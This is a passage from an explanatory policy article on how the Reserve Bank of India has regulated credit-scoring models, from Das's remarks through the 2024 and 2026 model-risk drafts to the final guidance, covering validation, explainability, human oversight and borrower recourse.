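There is some evidence that lending on alternative data helps people. Kanziga and colleagues cite research on M-Shwari, a mobile-phone loan service in Kenya. About 34% of eligible people took a loan, mostly in addition to their other credit, and the loans made households about 6 percentage points less likely to go without essentials after a bad shock. This supports digital credit in general, but doesn't show that providing it required a complex model.

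The Indian evidence is less encouraging. According to figures Murmu cited, first-time borrowers' share of new commercial lending fell from 52% in 2022–23 to 42% in 2025–26, although lenders had richer data and better analytical tools by then. If new lending grew by more than about 24% over those three years, lenders still reached more first-time borrowers than before, but there is no sign in the figures that better models have shifted lending towards newcomers. Murmu's example of success was a programme in which banks lend to savings groups, most of them women's groups. It began long before such models and now covers almost 100 million households.

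Lenders may not need opaque models to get the accuracy they want. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random good payer, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On Taiwanese credit card data, Kanziga and colleagues found an AUC of about 0.72 for logistic regression, the scorecard method, and about 0.775 for XGBoost, a popular tree-ensemble program. A hybrid model, which adds a correction from trees to a scorecard, scored 0.776. The plain scorecard therefore gives up some real accuracy, and the hybrid recovers it, but the tree correction is still opaque.

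Other models are readable throughout. An explainable boosting machine works like a scorecard with curves instead of fixed points, so an auditor can see how risk changes with, say, bank balance. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, tested this and another readable model on data from Lending Club, a US online lender. Using ten factors, 88.5% fewer than the full set, both models performed about as well as XGBoost. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a similar result outside credit, with the average AUCs of explainable boosting machines and XGBoost differing by 0.0001 across 24 real-world datasets.

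Lending Club's borrowers had credit histories, so the result may not hold for the phone and payment data that Malhotra hopes will help lenders reach people without such histories. A lender can check by fitting both kinds of model to its own loans. If the readable model predicts as well, the lender has little reason to use the opaque one.

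## Who must check the models, and how

Das left it to lenders to choose their lending models and check them. In his January 2024 interview at the Mint summit, the moderator asked whether the whole framework for personal lending needed another look. "It is for the banks to do it," Das replied, according to the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) transcript. He said that how to appraise a borrower was "not something which the regulators should be telling the banks", since banks collect depositors' money and lend it out. He compared the RBI to a coach or referee who points out what might need a second look.

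Within each lender, Das expected the management, the board and its audit or risk committees to judge how robust the models were. Directors can demand evidence from the people who build the models and read the loan files. The argument about depositors fits banks better than NBFCs, most of which take no deposits. But depositors are still exposed through banks' loans to NBFCs.

Das clearly wanted people to be responsible for the model, but it is only an inference that he wanted a person involved in every lending decision. He did not ask in the interview for a person to approve each loan. The nearest he had come was his FIBAC warning against relying "solely" on algorithms. A lender could heed that warning by having an officer read every application, or by having staff test the model regularly without reading any applications. The FIBAC passage goes on to discuss testing, which supports the second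 reading, but his complaint about automatic sanction letters and missing diligence supports the first.

### The first attempts at a rule

The RBI had considered auditable algorithms before Das gave any of these warnings. It set up a working group on digital lending in January 2021 and responded to the group's proposals in August 2022, in *Recommendations of the Working group on Digital Lending* (2022). It accepted for immediate implementation the proposal that lenders should assess a borrower's creditworthiness "in an auditable way", using facts such as age, occupation and income. The group also proposed that the underwriting algorithm itself "should be auditable", so that an auditor could identify its minimum standards and any potentially discriminatory factors. The RBI accepted this only in principle, pending further examination.

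For Ravi, the first proposal means the NBFC keeps a record of the income it relied on. Only the second would let an auditor find out how much his missed payment counted.

The first became a binding rule under the RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Digital Lending) Directions, 2025*, which required lenders to keep the borrower's details on record for audit. The provisions on creditworthiness and technology did not require algorithms to be auditable. The closest rule required apps that match borrowers with several lenders to treat similar borrowers consistently and document how the matching worked. The RBI has since marked these Directions as withdrawn. For NBFCs, the replacement is probably a chapter on digital lending in the RBI's draft *Reserve Bank of India (Non-Banking Financial Companies – Credit Facilities) Directions, 2025*.

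The RBI came closer to the second proposal on 5 August 2024, while Das was still governor, when it issued the draft circular *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* (2024). The draft set out a procedure for the regular retesting Das had requested. People independent of a model's developers would validate the model before use and at least once a year afterwards. They would review its assumptions and back-test it by comparing its past predictions with what happened. The model's outcomes would have to be "consistent, unbiased, explainable and verifiable".

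A board committee would also have to approve every credit model and every later change to its inputs or assumptions. That could have made it harder to keep models up to date, as Das wanted, because an analyst who wanted to recalibrate a scorecard by changing its starting value would probably have had to wait for the committee's next meeting.

The RBI released the draft for comment and it never took effect, although The Statesman reported it as a circular issued to lenders. It would have repealed the RBI's 2002 guidance on credit risk models, which instead stayed in force until two years after Das's term ended.

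### From Das's committee to the final guidance

Das announced on 6 December 2024, four days before his term ended, that the RBI would set up the FREE-AI committee, according to Informist's *To set up committee to form framework for ethical use of AI* (2024). RBI's *Statement on Developmental and Regulatory Policies* (2024) lists algorithmic bias and the explainability of decisions among the risks it gives as reasons for the committee. The RBI appointed the members on 26 December, under Das's successor, according to its *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement (FREE) of Artificial Intelligence(AI)* (2024).

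The committee's report came out on 13 August 2025. When the RBI (2026) published a new draft on model risk the following June, it presented the draft as a successor to both the report and the 2024 circular. Lenders now used models across many business processes, it explained, so the new draft covered all models and not just those for credit. It was also less strict:

| | August 2024 draft | June 2026 draft |
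|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Credit models | All models |
| Usual wording | "shall" | "should" |
| Board committee approves | Every credit model | High-risk models |
| Repeat validation | At least yearly | As often as the lender's own policy specifies |
| Explainability | Outcomes must be explainable | Explainable as far as the business process requires |
| Bias | Outcomes must be unbiased | Lender assesses fairness and reduces bias |

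The RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*, it applies to the same institutions as the June draft, from large banks to rural co-operatives and the smallest NBFCs. It also matches the draft on lenders' accountability, independent validation, risk tiers and human oversight. The article does not mention explainability, fairness, customer disclosure or complaints. The RBI's June proposals cover those subjects, but the final wording may differ.

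### Listing, ranking and validating a model

Suppose the NBFC that replaced its scorecard with 400 decision trees now follows the guidance. Under the June draft, it first records the model in an inventory, along with the model's owner, developer, validator, approver, risk tier and intended use. It should not use any model missing from the inventory. Recording the intended use could prevent the NBFC from scoring delivery riders with a model built on salaried borrowers, provided somebody compares the entry with the actual applicants.

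The NBFC then assigns a risk tier. EconoTimes reports that under the final guidance, the tier should reflect the model's materiality (how much depends on it), its complexity and its possible effects on consumers and the lender. The lender devises its own scale. Suppose it scores materiality and complexity from 1 to 5 and takes the average. The trees get 5 for materiality, because they decide every loan, and 4 for complexity. Their average of 4.5 puts them in the high tier. The old scorecard decided the same loans, so it also gets 5 for materiality, but it gets only 1 for complexity. Its average of 3 puts it in the medium tier.

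In the June draft, the RBI warned against this kind of averaging, saying that low complexity should not lower a highly material model's risk rating too much. If the lender used the higher of the two scores instead of the average, both models would be high-risk. For AI models, the RBI added the degree of autonomy as a factor.

Because the trees are high-risk, the board's risk committee must approve them. Before it does, independent validators check their data, assumptions, design and performance. If the NBFC bought the model, it must still arrange this validation itself, even if the vendor supplies a certificate.

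Under the June draft, the validators' report could take up to three months to reach the committee after they finished. If the model was already failing, losses could build up in that time. The invented lender that lost ₹800 on its average loan would lose ₹2.4 million if it made 1,000 loans a month. Lenders were also to monitor models continuously for data drift, in which the applicants change, and concept drift, in which the same facts about an applicant come to imply a different risk. Das's warning about ageing assumptions covers both kinds of drift.

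Validation is a heavier burden for small lenders. Suppose it costs ₹500,000 and the lender expects to earn ₹4,480 per loan. A lender making 50,000 loans a year would spend about 0.2% of its expected profit on validation, but one making 500 loans would spend 22%. A co-operative bank with a single analyst also has nobody independent to do the work. Even a lender that avoids AI may have models to validate, because a pricing spreadsheet can count as one. Buying a model doesn't remove the burden, because under the June draft the board's risk committee was to give every bought-in model extra oversight, even a simple scorecard.

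In the draft, the RBI said a lender's controls should be "commensurate with the nature, scale and complexity" of its operations. That could reduce how thorough a validation has to be, but every model still needs one. The 2024 draft had expressly allowed lenders to hire outside experts as validators. Small lenders could perhaps share a validator, though one with many clients might repeat the same mistake at all of them.

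### Models that nobody can fully explain

Under the June draft, each lender sets its own explainability threshold, with a higher one for models that make material decisions or significantly affect customers. The NBFC might, for example, require its software to give the same main reason for a refusal in at least 95 of 100 repeat runs.

If the trees fall short, the NBFC could still use them with extra controls, including more validation, continuous monitoring, limits on use and ways to corroborate the model's outputs before acting on them. To corroborate them, it could run the old scorecard alongside the trees and send an officer every file on which the results differ. If the lender receives 3,000 applications a day and the results differ on 5% of them, eight officers could review those 150 files by reading up to twenty each.

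This would catch some odd decisions, but agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because models fitted to the same past loans can share outdated assumptions and bias.

To address vendors' secrecy, the June draft told lenders to secure audit rights in the contract for themselves and their supervisors, as well as an exit plan and enough technical documentation to validate the model. If the vendor still withheld information about an AI model, the lender could keep using the model but was to identify and reduce the resulting risks, for instance by limiting its use.

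The lender must validate every model but may keep one whose workings it has not seen. It can partly validate such a model by testing its predictions. The NBFC could submit several thousand old applications whose outcomes it knows and compare the vendor's predictions with the actual defaults. This would show how well the model would have done on those loans, if the vendor had not already used them for training. It would not reveal an assumption that held throughout those years and is about to fail, which was Das's original concern.

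The June draft told lenders to look for discriminatory outputs, conduct a fairness assessment and recalibrate or redesign the model if necessary. For a complex model, they could consider limiting its complexity or the factors it uses. The RBI proposed no measure of fairness and no pass mark, and the usual tests can conflict, so a lender could pick one that its model passes. The draft also said in one line that lenders should not use "any model that harms consumer", which, taken literally, would ban every credit model because each one wrongly refuses some applicants.

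### People who can overrule the model

EconoTimes reports that the final guidance calls for "robust human oversight" of AI models, with people able to intervene, override a decision, or suspend or deactivate the system. This goes further than anything Das said in the interview, but it doesn't require a person to approve each loan. The June draft accepted several arrangements, including human-in-the-loop, where a person approves each decision before it takes effect, and human-on-the-loop, where a person watches the system and steps in when necessary.

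Under the first option, the NBFC would need 150 officers to read all 3,000 daily applications, which would cancel most of the saving from using a model. For small loans, lenders will probably choose the second.

The draft listed kill switches as one example of how to reduce risk, but the press concentrated on them. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported that no AI model should operate without a means of shutting it down immediately. Switching off a lending model is technically simple, but people will still apply for loans the next day, so the draft also called for a fallback, such as manual work or a back-up model. An NBFC could go back to its old scorecard within hours if it had kept it up to date, but would otherwise have to choose between an outdated model and almost no lending.

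Oversight also fails if reviewers simply accept the model's decisions. This tendency, called automation bias, gets worse when people are tired or have too many files. Suppose the model gets 20 of every 1,000 decisions wrong and a reviewer overrides only two. Even if both overrides are right, the reviewer has missed 90% of the errors. The lender can't tell this from the override rate alone, because a reviewer working with an excellent model would also override few decisions.

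According to EconoTimes, reviews under the RBI's final guidance should address automation bias, excessive reliance on automated results and decision fatigue. In its June draft, the RBI also said that reviewers should have the expertise to challenge the model, and that lenders should periodically review the record of overrides. It did not say how to find out whether a reviewer is deferring to the model. A lender could slip in some files with known errors and count how many each reviewer catches, or have officers record their own decision before they see the model's.

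Overrides are also risky, because an officer can use them to approve a friend or refuse someone from a disliked community. The 2024 draft addressed this by requiring lenders to document every subjective override in a form auditors could check.

AI agents are harder to oversee because they carry out a series of steps towards a goal. A lending agent might collect Ravi's documents, query the credit bureau, score him, set a price and send the sanction letter. If each of ten steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 90% of the time. Someone who reviews only the final letter may not notice that the agent misread a bank statement earlier. Under the June draft, the inventory would record which models feed others and the risk tier would reflect the agent's autonomy, but the draft had no separate rules for agents.

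In a speech that the RBI posted four days after issuing the guidance, deputy governor Swaminathan asked whether accountability would remain clear as machines gain autonomy (IANS, 2026, *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks*). His example was a customer's AI assistant that moves money without the customer intending it. In lending, the lender already clearly answers for its algorithms, as Malhotra reminded banks in August 2026 (Raj, 2026, *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*), but that doesn't help the bank find an agent's mistake.

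### What a refused applicant can find out

Ravi might never learn that the decision to refuse him came from a model. Under the June draft, lenders were to tell users when they were dealing with an AI system, explain its limitations and let customers switch to a human on request. These rules applied to models that have an interface with customers. That clearly includes a chatbot, but it is less clear that it includes a model made of 400 decision trees, which runs on a server and which Ravi never deals with directly.

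The June draft also didn't entitle Ravi to a reason, although Malhotra later endorsed that right for small businesses. It required outputs to be explainable "to the extent required for the business process", so a lender could comply by explaining them only to its own staff. Without a reason, Ravi can't tell whether another lender wrongly reported his late payment as missed, and he has little to base a complaint on.

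Ravi could still complain under the draft, which told lenders to extend their complaints procedures to consumer-facing models. For digital loans, the RBI Directions of 2025 let a borrower go to the RBI's ombudsman if the lender rejected the complaint, gave an unsatisfactory reply or did not reply within 30 days. However, that rule referred to "the borrower", and Ravi never became a borrower.

### How binding the guidance is

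In the 2024 draft, the RBI invoked its powers under three Acts of Parliament and gave lenders six months to validate their existing models. The June draft was guidance intended "to assist" lenders. It set no compliance deadline or penalties, and the RBI's binding Directions would prevail over it in any conflict. EconoTimes also uses "should" to describe most of the final provisions.

There is a reasonable case for the softer wording, because the guidance covers everything from a national bank's neural network to a co-operative's spreadsheet, and a rule strict enough for the neural network would be excessive for the spreadsheet. The softer wording also fits Das's view that appraisal is the lender's job. But the RBI could have kept "shall" for high-risk models and used "should" for the rest, since the tiers already separate them.

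Guidance can still have force because RBI supervisors inspect these lenders and can ask to see the inventory and the validation reports. A bank with neither will struggle to argue that it manages its models well. Smaller lenders that expect less scrutiny have less reason to comply. EconoTimes reports that the RBI may add requirements for AI but has given no timetable.
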